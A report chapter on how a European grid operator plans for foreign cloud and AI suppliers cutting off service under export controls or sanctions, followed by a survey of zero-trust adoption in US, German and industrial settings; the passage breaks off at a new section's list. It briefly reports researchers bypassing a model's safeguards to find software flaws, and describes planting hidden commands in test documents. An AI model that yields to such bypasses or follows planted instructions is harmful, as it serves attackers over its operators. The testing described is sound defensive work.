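Encryption and access checks limit what a foreign company can read or reach, but they can't make it keep a server running. A cloud company can obey a cut-off order without decrypting anything, by closing the grid operator's account or switching off the machines. Nobody, including the grid operator, can then reach the data on them. The policy decision point doesn't help either, because a request it approves still needs a running server to answer it.

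Each check also depends on another working service, such as a certificate authority or a key server. The grid operator now runs most of these services in its own country, but it still has nowhere to run its language models except the foreign supplier's infrastructure.

### Anthropic's models in June 2026

The American company Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.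 The directive gave no details of the government's security concern.

The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need real-time nationality checks. Such checks might have kept the models running for Americans, but a European utility would still have lost access.

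The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised access "as quickly as possible" to customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but gave no date. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos following government approval on 26 June, but foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

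In central Europe the directive arrived at 11:21 on a Friday night, so a continuity plan has to work without the day staff. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers who had tested one of them could switch to it. When Fable came back, it had a new filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The service passes blocked requests to an older model.

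According to Chavez, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to withdraw a working AI model, so 19 days is a single data point. The dispute also ended quickly because Anthropic could change what the government objected to, and a customer that is itself sanctioned may have no such fix available.

### The prosecutor's mailbox

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. JusticeInfo, citing the Associated Press, reports that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

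Microsoft has disputed its part in this ever since. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists. Such statements can be accurate about the court as a whole even though one official lost his mailbox.

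On 10 February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling the British House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that ending Khan's access was "the ICC's decision" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court with Parliament, whose digital service decides whether a member's email works. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company again said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended its services. Chavez adds that the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service entirely.

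If those reports are right, the court itself may have disabled the account, but only to avoid losing email for everyone. A grid operator could face the same choice if its chief executive were sanctioned. The operator should specify in its plan who makes that decision, and should set up a working mailbox for the executive with another provider beforehand.

The International Criminal Court decided in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative (University of Reading, *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech*, 2025). The replacement became urgent a year later. On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, 2026). American companies have six months to end their business with the court, which also loses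 access to American financial services and the dollar.

An order against a product leaves a customer free to use other products, even from the same company. But sanctions against the customer can cut off all its American suppliers at once, so a second American model company would not work as a backup. The grid operator therefore plans for losing every American service without notice. If it does get six months, it can use that time to move in an orderly way.

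### What a supplier can withdraw remotely

A continuity plan starts with a list of everything a foreign company could switch off. Many organisations don't have such a list. In *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, complains that the British government could not say how much it spends on IT or with which companies.

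| What a supplier can withdraw | What stops | How soon | The grid operator's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Rented GPUs; access to the encrypted backup | At once | A model server at home; a second backup at another home site |
| Access to the hosted model | Answers to hard questions | At once | The open-weight model, or a specialist |
| Software licences | Programs that check their licence online | At the next check, perhaps weeks later | Licences that work offline |
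| Website certificate | The chat page, because browsers show a warning | On expiry, or sooner if the issuer revokes it | An account with a certificate authority in another country, and a prepared change to the DNS record that names the authority |
| Updates | Nothing at first | The risk grows with each unrepaired flaw | Isolation, and a date for replacement |
| Payment services | Foreign subscriptions | When the next bill is due | Another bank and currency |

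Contracts and invoices will not reveal every dependency, because a domestic program may still contact a foreign licence server. The grid operator therefore builds a test copy of its system and blocks all connections to foreign suppliers for a week. It also sets the copy's clock forward by 90 days, which exposes licences and certificates that would expire during a long cut-off.

### How long each function can wait

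The next step is to decide how long the company can do without each function. The limit should depend on the work, since staff can often do the same job for a while with simpler tools.

| Function | Tolerable outage | What staff or customers use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Public outage map | 15 minutes | A plain page on a domestic server |
| Finding the right page in the switching manuals | 30 minutes | Keyword search at home, then printed manuals |
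| Chatbot | 4 hours, or 1 hour in a storm | Telephone line and outage map |
| Drafting work orders | 2 days | Staff write them |
| Answers to hard questions | 3 weeks | The weaker model, or a specialist |
| Security fixes for edge devices | 30 days | Stricter firewall rules |

The outage limit for hard questions is slightly longer than the Anthropic suspension lasted, so the company does without a second hosted model, which would have needed its own contract and tests.

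The British Parliament faced a milder disruption on 13 November 2026, when Microsoft 365 failed worldwide. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026), a written answer from the House of Commons Commission, says that members and staff lost access to email and some other services, but continuity arrangements kept chamber business going. Normal service was back by 18:00. A fault is easier to survive than a cut-off order because the supplier is trying to restore service. Parliament is still reviewing how it would contact and support members if its normal services were unavailable. The grid operator keeps its emergency contact list on paper and on a domestic phone system so that it can still reach people in that situation.

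### A substitute model at home

The grid operator's main model is open-weight, so it can keep a complete copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody can withdraw this copy remotely. But the weights alone are useless. The company also stores the program that runs the model, the table that turns text into tokens, the GPU drivers, and the hash of each file, and it checks that the whole set starts on a machine with no internet connection.

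The operator has to buy the GPUs for its local server in advance, because an export control that stops the cloud service could also stop chip deliveries. While the cloud service is still running, the local server answers questions about relay settings and other documents that are not allowed to leave the building, so staff use and maintain it every day.

Instructions and tools also have to work with more than one model. The gateway uses one internal format for prompts and tool calls, and a small adapter translates it for each model. The company avoids features that exist only in one operator's service, such as stored conversations or a proprietary agent builder. It keeps a separate version of its instructions for each model, since wording that works well with one can work poorly with another.

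Embeddings are harder to move. A search compares the embedding of a question with those of the stored passages, and the comparison only works if the same model made both. If the company relied on a foreign embedding service and that service stopped, it would have to process all 50,000 passages again with another model before anyone could search by meaning. The company already runs its embedding model in its own country, so it only needs a spare copy.

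Contract terms can also differ between hosted models. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to help it investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A company that switches models in a hurry could accept a retention rule it would normally refuse, so it should check the terms of possible replacements beforehand.

### Testing a weaker substitute

The home server runs the same open-weight model as the rented GPUs, but it also has to take over questions that went to the stronger hosted model. It may answer those badly, refuse them or produce tool calls in the wrong format. The grid operator tests this before it needs the substitute:

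1. Staff collect 600 past questions and remove the names. Of these, 300 concern switching manuals, 200 come from the chatbot and 100 went to the hosted model. An expert records the correct answer and source page for each.
2. Both models answer all the questions through the normal gateway, with the same passages and placeholders.
3. Ordinary code checks whether each answer links to the right page, keeps the placeholders intact and calls only permitted tools.
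4. Engineers and customer-service staff grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Testers add hidden commands to some of the documents, because one model may follow a command that another ignores.
6. For each type of question, the company decides whether the substitute may answer, may only link to documents, or must pass the question to a person.

If the substitute makes no serious error on the 300 switching questions, its true error rate could still be about 1%. If engineers ask 500 questions a day, that could mean five serious errors daily. So during a cut-off, when people are in a hurry, engineers still have to follow the manual itself when switching, never the model's answer.

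The company repeats the test whenever it changes a model or its instructions, and again before it returns to a suspended model. Testing before the return is necessary because the model may no longer accept the same requests. An engineer using Fable 5 to debug control software, for example, might have found after 1 July that the new filter blocked requests that had worked in June.

### Three-quarters of the peak

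One domestic server, running at 2,500 tokens a second, can handle 75% of the requests in the busiest hour. The other 6,000 would have to wait or get no answer from the model.

The engineers need very little of this capacity. If 12% of their 500 daily questions come in the busiest hour, they use

500 × 0.12 × 500 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8 tokens a second,

about 0.3% of the server. The gateway puts them first, and almost the whole shortage falls on the chatbot. Among customers, it gives priority to those with medical equipment and those who are without power.

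The company can also reduce the model's work by using ordinary code to answer many questions about bills and planned outages from a template, and by having the model write shorter replies. The table shows the effect on the busiest hour.

| Measure | Tokens a second needed | Load on one server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,333 | 133% |
| Templates answer 30% of questions | 2,333 | 93% |
| Average answer of 375 tokens | 2,500 | 100% |
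| Average answer of 300 tokens | 2,000 | 80% |
| Templates and 300-token answers | 1,400 | 56% |

A server at 100% load has no spare capacity, so each small burst of requests creates a queue. The last option leaves a comfortable margin on a normal day, but in a storm requests might triple, which would raise the load to 168% even with both measures.

A second server would cut the load to 67% and end the need for rationing, and if one machine failed, the grid operator would be no worse off than with a single server. The operator still decides to buy only one, because the shortage affects customers who can also use the telephone and the outage map, and a second server would do little on most days. It accepts that a hardware fault during a cut-off would stop the chatbot and send engineers back to keyword search. A hospital or an emergency service would probably decide differently.

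### Rehearsing the switch

Twice a year the company blocks its own connection to the foreign cloud, once during office hours and once on a Friday night. The rehearsal goes as follows:

1. The gateway records repeated failures and alerts the person on call, who can order the switch without asking a manager.
2. The gateway sends engineers' requests to the home server and changes the chatbot to templates and short answers.
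3. Staff telephone the cloud company and check official announcements to find out whether this is a fault or an order, and whether the order names the grid operator.
4. If it is an order, they disconnect the external key manager, which makes the stored copies of the weights in the cloud unreadable.
5. Staff work without the foreign services for two days and note everything that fails.
6. The substitute's answers from those two days go through the same grading as the test questions.

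A two-day exercise can reveal problems that a one-hour exercise would miss, such as a nightly job that needs a foreign server. The call in step 3 is simulated, but the people who would make the real one should know the number and what they are allowed to say. Lawyers also need to check whether American citizens on staff may keep working on the affected systems, because sanctions can apply to them personally.

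### What suppliers promise

Foreign suppliers offer various assurances in response to these worries. Microsoft promises to contest orders that would suspend its European operations, and Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that it would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". These promises are useful, especially if the order is legally weak. But the Anthropic order took effect on the evening it arrived, and few courts would rule within the 30 minutes the engineers can wait.

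Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the company had to stop its service. This resembles escrow, where a third party holds source code and releases it under agreed conditions. A critic quoted by NL Times saw no use in the copy for a customer. A customer could not run the service from the code alone, because a cloud service also needs data centres, trained staff and the keys that sign updates, and a hosted model needs its weights. The copy could still be useful if a capable partner has practised with the code. A home organisation should ask who can release the code, whether American export rules might forbid its use, and whether anybody has built a working service from the copy.

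Local suppliers may also stop. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court, according to *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), by the Russian IT news site CNews. The article attributes such decisions to fear of American sanctions, although the United States had not yet acted against the court as a whole. The EU has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". Even if the EU used it, a small supplier would have to choose which law to break. The grid operator therefore asks local suppliers how much of their business depends on American banks, software and customers.

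Disconnected operation is the most useful offer, because the software runs in the customer's building and can work without the supplier's network. Milward described Microsoft's version, Azure Local, as running disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", so a customer needs to know how long it can run disconnected, which workloads it covers and what happens when the period ends. Chavez mentions a Google cloud for the strictest requirements that can be fully air-gapped, with no outside connection. The supplier can't switch off such a system remotely, but it can still withhold updates and replacement parts.

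Jake Madders, co-founder of a British hosting company, argues in Computer Weekly's *Why legal control beats location in data sovereignty* that customers should write exit routes into the contract and test them. Madders sells an alternative to the big American clouds, but his advice is sound, because an untested right to export data is of little use if the export takes a month and the supplier closes the account immediately.

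Governments could also promise restraint. After the June order, leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel to restore access for approved allies and companies. Chavez proposes a US law limiting the government's power to cut off foreign customers, with notice in ordinary cases and continued service for essential public systems. Without such a law, a change of policy can end these promises. The same continuity plan would also cover a supplier that withdraws or limits service for its own reasons, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite network without any American order.

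### After the updates stop

Most software keeps working when its updates end, but the program that runs a language model, the GPU drivers and the operating system will all turn out to have flaws that attackers can exploit. If the program is open-source, the company can get fixes from developers in other countries or write them itself. It depends on the chip maker for fixes to drivers and firmware. The model's weights can stay as they are because they are only numbers, although the model's knowledge slowly goes out of date.

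Governments sometimes allow a transition period. When the United States banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, it let American users receive updates for a time. It also licensed supplies to Huawei so that existing networks could keep running. Chavez notes that both decisions were discretionary, so no customer has a right to the same treatment.

The grid operator gives each unsupported component an end date and restricts its connections until then. A model server behind the gateway can run for perhaps a year, because it only exchanges text with one other machine. A firewall that faces the internet gets 30 days, since attackers can reach it directly. The operator stores an already configured replacement from a manufacturer in another country.

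### When the home site fails

Moving all services to domestic data centres reduces dependence on foreign suppliers but can concentrate the services in one place. During the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian forces bombed Amazon data centres in two neighbouring countries. Fierce Network's *Sovereign cloud and AI* uses the attacks to argue that a country with one main site for its protected services has a single point of failure. It adds that a regional blackout, a cyberattack or an accidental deletion could have the same result. Michael Reid, head of the network company Megaport, recommends a backup outside the main cloud. Megaport sells connections between data centres and would profit from such backups, but the bombings show that the risk is real.

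The danger is greater than usual for a grid operator because its computers need the electricity it supplies. In a large blackout, its chatbot would be busiest just as the operator's own building lost power. The home server, the gateway and the sign-in service therefore need a generator with fuel for several days.

The foreign cloud is a good backup for this kind of failure. Suppose the home site and the foreign cloud are each unavailable for 1% of the year. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both are down at once for

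8,760 hours × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9 hours a year.

A political crisis could bring both an attack at home and a cut-off from abroad. If the foreign cloud were unavailable during 10% of the time that the home site was down, the result would be

8,760 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 8.8 hours,

ten times as long, though still far better than the 88 hours a year with one site. Two home sites in different regions protect against a fire or a local blackout, but in a war an enemy could attack both. An operator from a third country could replace the American cloud as the backup and make a simultaneous failure less likely.

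Strict data protection laws may prevent a company from keeping a full backup abroad, and Fierce Network gives Germany as an example. Encrypting the backup before upload removes much of the concern about secrecy, but the company still has to check whether the law permits storing it there.

The foreign backup is also useless without its key. Five employees hold parts of an offline copy of the key, and three parts are enough to rebuild it. If all five worked at headquarters, one attack could destroy both the data and the means of restoring it. Three of them therefore live in different regions, far from both home sites, and the company has agreed on a place outside the country where they could meet.

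## How public bodies and critical-infrastructure operators apply zero trust, and what they criticise

Governments have been introducing zero trust into hundreds of agencies at once, while working with old equipment, tight budgets and many separate IT departments. The United States started early, and its auditors have published detailed reports on the results. American agencies have also written guidance for industrial sites, which the grid operator can use in its substations.

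### The American programme

In May 2021 an executive order told US agencies to adopt zero trust. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, published the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* for civilian agencies. Its stated aim is "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity". Agencies had until the end of September 2024 to meet goals for identity, devices, networks, applications and data.

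The Defense Department's October 2022 strategy has a longer list, with 152 activities, of which 91 are for a "target level" and 61 more are for an "advanced level". The deadline for the target level is 30 September 2027, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. That date applies to ordinary IT, for which Resnick (2025), in *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, a presentation from the Defense Department's zero-trust office, gives 2032 for the advanced level. For operational technology (OT), such as substation equipment, the provisional dates are 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level.

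The NSA guidelines of January 2026 sort the 91 target-level activities into three phases. The 14 activities in the first phase collect information about users, devices, data and applications. The 36 in the second build a secure foundation, and the 41 in the third begin to connect the separate tools. Data accounts for 17 activities, more than any other area, and networks account for 10. The agency has not yet written guidelines for the advanced level.

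Identity is a good example of what an activity involves. Suppose a military depot has a spare-parts program with its own list of users and passwords. Several activities on the list apply to it, and together they amount to roughly this:

1. Staff list everyone who has an account, including people who left years ago.
2. They connect the program to a central identity provider, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.
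3. They switch off the program's own passwords, so that nobody can bypass the central sign-in.
4. They link accounts to personnel records. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the account closes or its rights change automatically.
5. They set the program to refuse anyone whom no rule explicitly allows.

Each step is simple for one program, but the department has thousands. Arrington, a senior Pentagon technology official, told a House committee that all the department's systems had to connect to an identity provider by the last quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026. Automatic account management has to follow a year later. MeriTalk, a government IT news site, reported that the department reissued the order in December 2025 and added monthly progress reviews.

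*DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) was still looking for a company to prototype a department-wide identity service almost six weeks after the 2026 deadline. Systems could still have met the deadline by joining another provider. But DISA calls the service the "critical first layer" of the department's zero-trust design, and less than eleven months remained to build the rest on it.

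### What the auditors found

Shortly before the 2024 deadline for civilian agencies, the government's chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the 24 largest agencies were all "in the high 90% range" and the overall figure was 87%, according to GovExec's *Major agencies are close to meeting September zero trust deadline* (2024).

Two years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported less favourable results. Its *Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the zero-trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies with federal guidance and finds that only five plans met all of it. GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed with their recommendations, and four took no position.

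Some of the gaps are basic. The Energy Department had not fully identified the people and programs that use its IT. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that nine agencies had not fully recorded how far zero trust had progressed on their most important systems. GAO told agencies including the Department of Homeland Security to complete this record. The scale that agencies use for it was written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of that department.

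Martorana was describing progress on the 2022 goals, while GAO was checking plans, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. The quality of an agency's plan does not show how much of the work it has done, so Bracken's headline goes too far.

The Pentagon has further to go. In February 2025 it was 14% of the way to its 2027 goal, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). About 28 months had passed since the strategy appeared, and about 31 remained:

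14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 percentage points a month so far

86 ÷ 31 ≈ 2.8 percentage points a month needed.

The department would have to work more than five times as fast. That is more achievable than it looks, because the early months go into planning and buying, and one new identity service can advance many systems at once. No newer overall percentage is public.

Two audits from 2025 show why progress was slow. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) examined zero-trust planning in 11 of the department's 45 components. Seven had submitted complete plans, three had submitted plans that lacked required elements, and one had submitted none. Some officials said they first had to find out what equipment they owned. The department had also not finished its zero-trust policies for OT and weapon systems. GAO (2025) reviewed 24 of the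 department's business IT programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline.

Civilian agencies mostly blamed a lack of staff and money. In an earlier review of a CISA monitoring programme, officials from 21 of 23 agencies told GAO that they had not fully implemented the programme's tools for protecting networks and data. Several agencies in that review also mentioned a lack of guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services said it had no central plan because it consists of many separate agencies and prefers to track each one's progress.

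Weak enforcement adds to the delay. More than 75% of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services, and CISA has no power to make them comply, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026).

### Zero trust in a substation

NIST left industrial environments out of its practice guide, so for years operators of power plants and substations had to adapt guidance written for office IT. In April 2026 CISA, the FBI and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State published guidance for these operators. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (OT) calls the blanket use of office-style controls in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible".

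Industrial equipment often runs around the clock for decades, and many older devices cannot check a password or keep a useful log. A routine security scan can knock an old controller offline, and staff may have to wait months for a maintenance window to install an update. A failed access check is also more serious in a substation than in an office, because it can stop an engineer from dealing with a fault.

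That risk grows with every service a check relies on. Suppose a technician's access to a substation computer depends on five services: the network link, the identity provider, the decision point, the relay server for remote access and the server that lists revoked certificates. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the technician is locked out for

(1 − 0.999⁵) × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours a year.

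The agencies therefore call emergency access "non-negotiable". They recommend "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal checks in an emergency, expire soon afterwards and leave a detailed record. These accounts weaken security a little because attackers can look for them too, but that is a reasonable trade-off in a substation.

CISA and its partners advise putting security checks around devices too old to run their own. A "jump host", a hardened computer that serves as the only way in from outside, requires two proofs of identity before anyone can reach the old device. A gateway can send the device's unprotected messages through an encrypted connection. Operators should choose new equipment with these protections built in.

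The agencies consider signing messages more important than encrypting them on most industrial networks. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody changed it. If the certificate behind the signature expires, the receiver can still read the command and decide what to do, whereas an expired certificate on an encrypted link can stop all communication. The agencies still want encryption wherever traffic crosses a telecoms company's lines.

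They also recommend dividing the site into segments that can keep working if outside connections fail. This suits a foreign-operated system particularly well, because a segment that needs nothing from outside keeps working through a cut-off order as well as a cyberattack. Suppliers should get the same limited, supervised access that the grid operator already gives the cloud company's engineers. However, the agencies note that products for detecting attacks on computers increasingly need a connection to the vendor's cloud, and that versions without one are becoming harder to buy, which makes self-sufficient sites harder to build. They suggest downloading updates to an intermediate server, much as the grid operator already does for its edge devices.

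The guidance does not deal with AI. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries had published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

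The table applies both documents to the AI devices that watch the grid operator's substation equipment.

| Advice | What the grid operator does |
|---|---|
| Separate the identity systems for office and OT | It runs a second, small sign-in service and certificate authority for the substations. A stolen office password opens nothing there |
| Provide emergency access | Each substation has a sealed one-time password. Using it alerts the control room, and the company replaces it the same day |
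| Avoid disturbing old equipment | It finds out what is on the network by listening to traffic, without sending test messages |
| Control remote access | Its technicians connect through a jump host at fixed times, and the company records each session |
| Test the AI | Technicians inspect some equipment before they see the device's result, and the company counts the faults that each missed |
| Keep people in charge, and fail safely | The control room decides what to do about a warning. Switching and grid protection work without the device |

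The company previously used one identity provider for everything. The separate sign-in service requires extra servers and administrators, and technicians need two accounts, but an attacker who takes over the office sign-in cannot use it to enter the substations.

The control room previously accepted warnings only from devices with valid certificates, so it could reject a fault warning from a device whose certificate had expired while it was offline. Following the advice on certificates, it now accepts warnings for 30 days after a certificate expires and marks them as unverified. It still refuses certificates that the company has revoked. A thief whose theft of a key went unnoticed could send false warnings for longer, but the worst result would be an unnecessary trip to a substation.

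The company also decides in advance when to disconnect equipment. CISA and its partners say that shutting down may be safer if attackers have reached a safety network, but that a plant can keep running if they have reached only a disconnected engineering workstation. The AI device resembles the workstation, so staff unplug it and leave the substation running. If attackers have changed the settings of the protection relays, the control room takes the affected line out of service and supplies customers by another route where it can.

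### Germany, NATO and Britain

The German federal government's *Eckpunkte einer Zero-Trust-IT-Sicherheitsarchitektur des Bundes* outlines a zero-trust design for its own IT. In it, the government acknowledges that it still relies mainly on defending the edge of its networks and does not consistently restrict users to the rights they need. It is also bringing IT together for about 168 authorities and up to 276,000 employees, which increases the damage that one failure could do.

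The German government's outline has five points: assume that a break-in has succeeded, trust nobody implicitly, grant minimal rights, monitor continuously, and train the people responsible. It sets no deadlines, but the government expects the work to take several years. It will first design a target system with the ministries and then choose measures. American agencies got deadlines first and are still completing their plans. Germany may avoid that problem, but without a deadline the work can easily lose out to more urgent projects.

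Germany also has to follow NATO's zero-trust policy of November 2023 wherever its authorities exchange NATO information. One of the policy's six principles is transparency, meaning that partners give each other the information they need for access decisions. A secret order to a cloud operator would undermine this transparency, because the operator would have to hide the order from its customer even though it should change the customer's access decision.

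Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published eight design principles for zero trust, the last of which is to choose services designed for it. The centre addresses foreign law in its separate cloud security principles, where it advises customers to find out where a provider keeps their data and which country's law applies.

### Is the cloud operator a possible adversary?

All these governments expect suppliers to get hacked. They say much less about a supplier that obeys another government.

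| Document | A hacked supplier | A supplier under a foreign order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidelines | All infrastructure may be compromised, so check every request | None of the 91 activity titles refers to this |
| CISA's OT guidance | Attackers may use vendor access, updates or firmware | Not discussed, though self-sufficient segments would help against a cut-off |
| German outline | Providers get minimal rights, and authorities check the supply chain | Foreign control matters when choosing the systems that make access decisions. There is no such rule for cloud operators |

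The American models omit this risk because US agencies mostly use American cloud companies, and an order from Washington to one of those companies is not a foreign threat to the agencies. But other countries have borrowed these models. The German outline adopts NIST's basic assumptions and recommends CISA's scale or a German adaptation of it, although Germany is exposed to the risk.

The German government rightly treats access-decision systems as critical components, and wants buyers to give special weight to whether a foreign state could directly or indirectly control the manufacturer. But the outline requires encryption only for stored data and data in transit, so an authority could follow all five points, buy a German decision system, and still run its language model on an American cloud that can read every prompt. The outline also concentrates on confidentiality and integrity rather than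 availability, so the authority could lose the model overnight if the provider were ordered to cut it off.

Other documents cover some of this in rules on ownership and certification, but an organisation that uses a zero-trust framework as its only checklist will miss those rules. The grid operator therefore asks the German question about every foreign-run component, including the GPU servers and the CDN.

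### Criticisms and replies

Money is the most common complaint. For the first two years of the civilian programme, OMB told agencies to find the money in their own budgets or apply to shared funds, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity*. FedScoop reported that the Justice Department has requested an extra $110.3 million for fiscal year 2027 to move to zero trust. That is almost three times the $38.5 million that Congress gave the whole fund in each of the past two years. A year earlier, the department asked for an $11.8 million increase for cybersecurity and did not get it.

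Total costs are hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* puts the Pentagon's cybersecurity request at $9.1 billion, which covers zero trust and much else. In response to concerns about complexity, the German government says common rules could replace many separate ones and simplify the whole system. This is plausible if authorities remove the old rules, but they have to maintain both sets until they do.

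Some buyers suspect that vendors put a zero-trust label on old products. CISA and its partners lend this some support by warning that tools alone do not achieve zero trust. The German government, meanwhile, expects the market to supply suitable products and plans to survey it. The grid operator tests whether each vendor's product refuses a valid user whose laptop lacks updates, and whether it cuts an open session within a minute after the company withdraws the user's rights. The operator then disconnects the product from the vendor's cloud and repeats both tests. A relabelled firewall would probably fail the first test, and a product that depends on a foreign service would fail once disconnected.

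A different objection is that progress scores may not show how safe an agency is. MeriTalk pointed out that Martorana did not explain exactly what her figures of 87% and above measured. A score can also rise because an agency has bought a tool that hardly anyone uses. CISA's Brandy Sanchez has defended measurement as a way to see what an agency needs next, and said the purpose was "not to grade agencies", according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades*. Scores can do that reasonably well, but they mislead the public when officials present them as a measure of safety.

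The Department of Veterans Affairs was one of the five agencies whose zero-trust plans met all the guidance in November 2026, but in June GAO had checked two of its cloud systems and recommended that it fully implement key security practices. GAO made the same recommendation to the State Department and the Small Business Administration.

Zero trust can also create new dependence. An organisation that used to rely on its own firewall may now need an outside identity provider, a network-security service and a monitoring service for every sign-in. If all three come from one country, that country's government can stop them all at once. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 had a similar effect by accident, when customers lost their websites and their staff sign-in at the same time.

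Standardisation makes the dependence worse, despite its advantages. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that DISA's director, Paul Stanton, says the Pentagon cannot move fast enough without a standard architecture. Common products are quicker to install and easier to train people on, and the Pentagon can buy them from companies subject to US law. A European utility that standardised on the same products would gain the speed but concentrate its foreign risk. It can get much of the benefit by standardising the interfaces, such as the format of sign-in tokens, while remaining free to change the products behind them.

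The guidance is also behind on AI agents. The NSA list uses the term "non-person entity" for devices and programs that need an identity, which fits an agent. But the only target-level title that mentions machine learning is about using it to label data. The German outline discusses AI mainly as a tool for making access decisions, which it says must always be explainable. Neither covers an agent that has valid rights and follows a hidden instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents and the principles from the BSI and ANSSI fill part of this gap, so an organisation has to combine several documents that use different terms.

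### Evidence that it works

The audits count plans, policies and installed tools. None of them measures whether intruders got in less often, moved less far or stayed for less time after an agency adopted zero trust. The argument for the programme therefore relies on reasoning about how attacks proceed and on individual incidents.

In December 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) reported a breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform. Experts took it as a sign that zero trust keeps changing and has no final state. Zero trust assumes that some intruders will get in, so the breach alone does not show that the approach failed. Judging that fairly would require knowing how much the intruders could reach once inside, and how much they could have reached under the old design.

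Comparing agencies would not settle the question quickly either. Suppose that an agency without good zero trust has a 20% chance of a serious breach each year, and that good zero trust halves it. If the five agencies with complete plans also had good protection, the chance that none of them suffered a breach in a given year would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If zero trust had no effect at all, the chance would still be

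0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A year without a breach at any of the five organisations would therefore be weak evidence. Researchers would need data from many more organisations or years, and honest reporting of incidents.

A single company can get a more useful measurement by testing its own systems. Once a year the grid operator gives outside testers an ordinary engineer's laptop and password, and counts how many systems they can enter in five days and how long staff take to notice. It then repeats the test with the access a compelled cloud company would have, which is full control of a rented test server holding invented documents. A good result in the first test is no evidence of a good result in the second, because the cloud company does not need to pass the checks that stop the engineer's laptop.

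## Deciding which workloads may run on foreign infrastructure

The grid operator has so far protected its AI system one part at a time. It also needs a rule for where each new task may run, or every project will repeat the same debate. The rule should apply to workloads, meaning single tasks with their own data. For example, customers use the open-weight model to check when their bill is due, and engineers use it to look up how to isolate a transformer. A single decision for the whole model would treat both tasks alike, although a leak from the engineers' task would do far more harm.

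### Five questions for each workload

The company asks the following questions:

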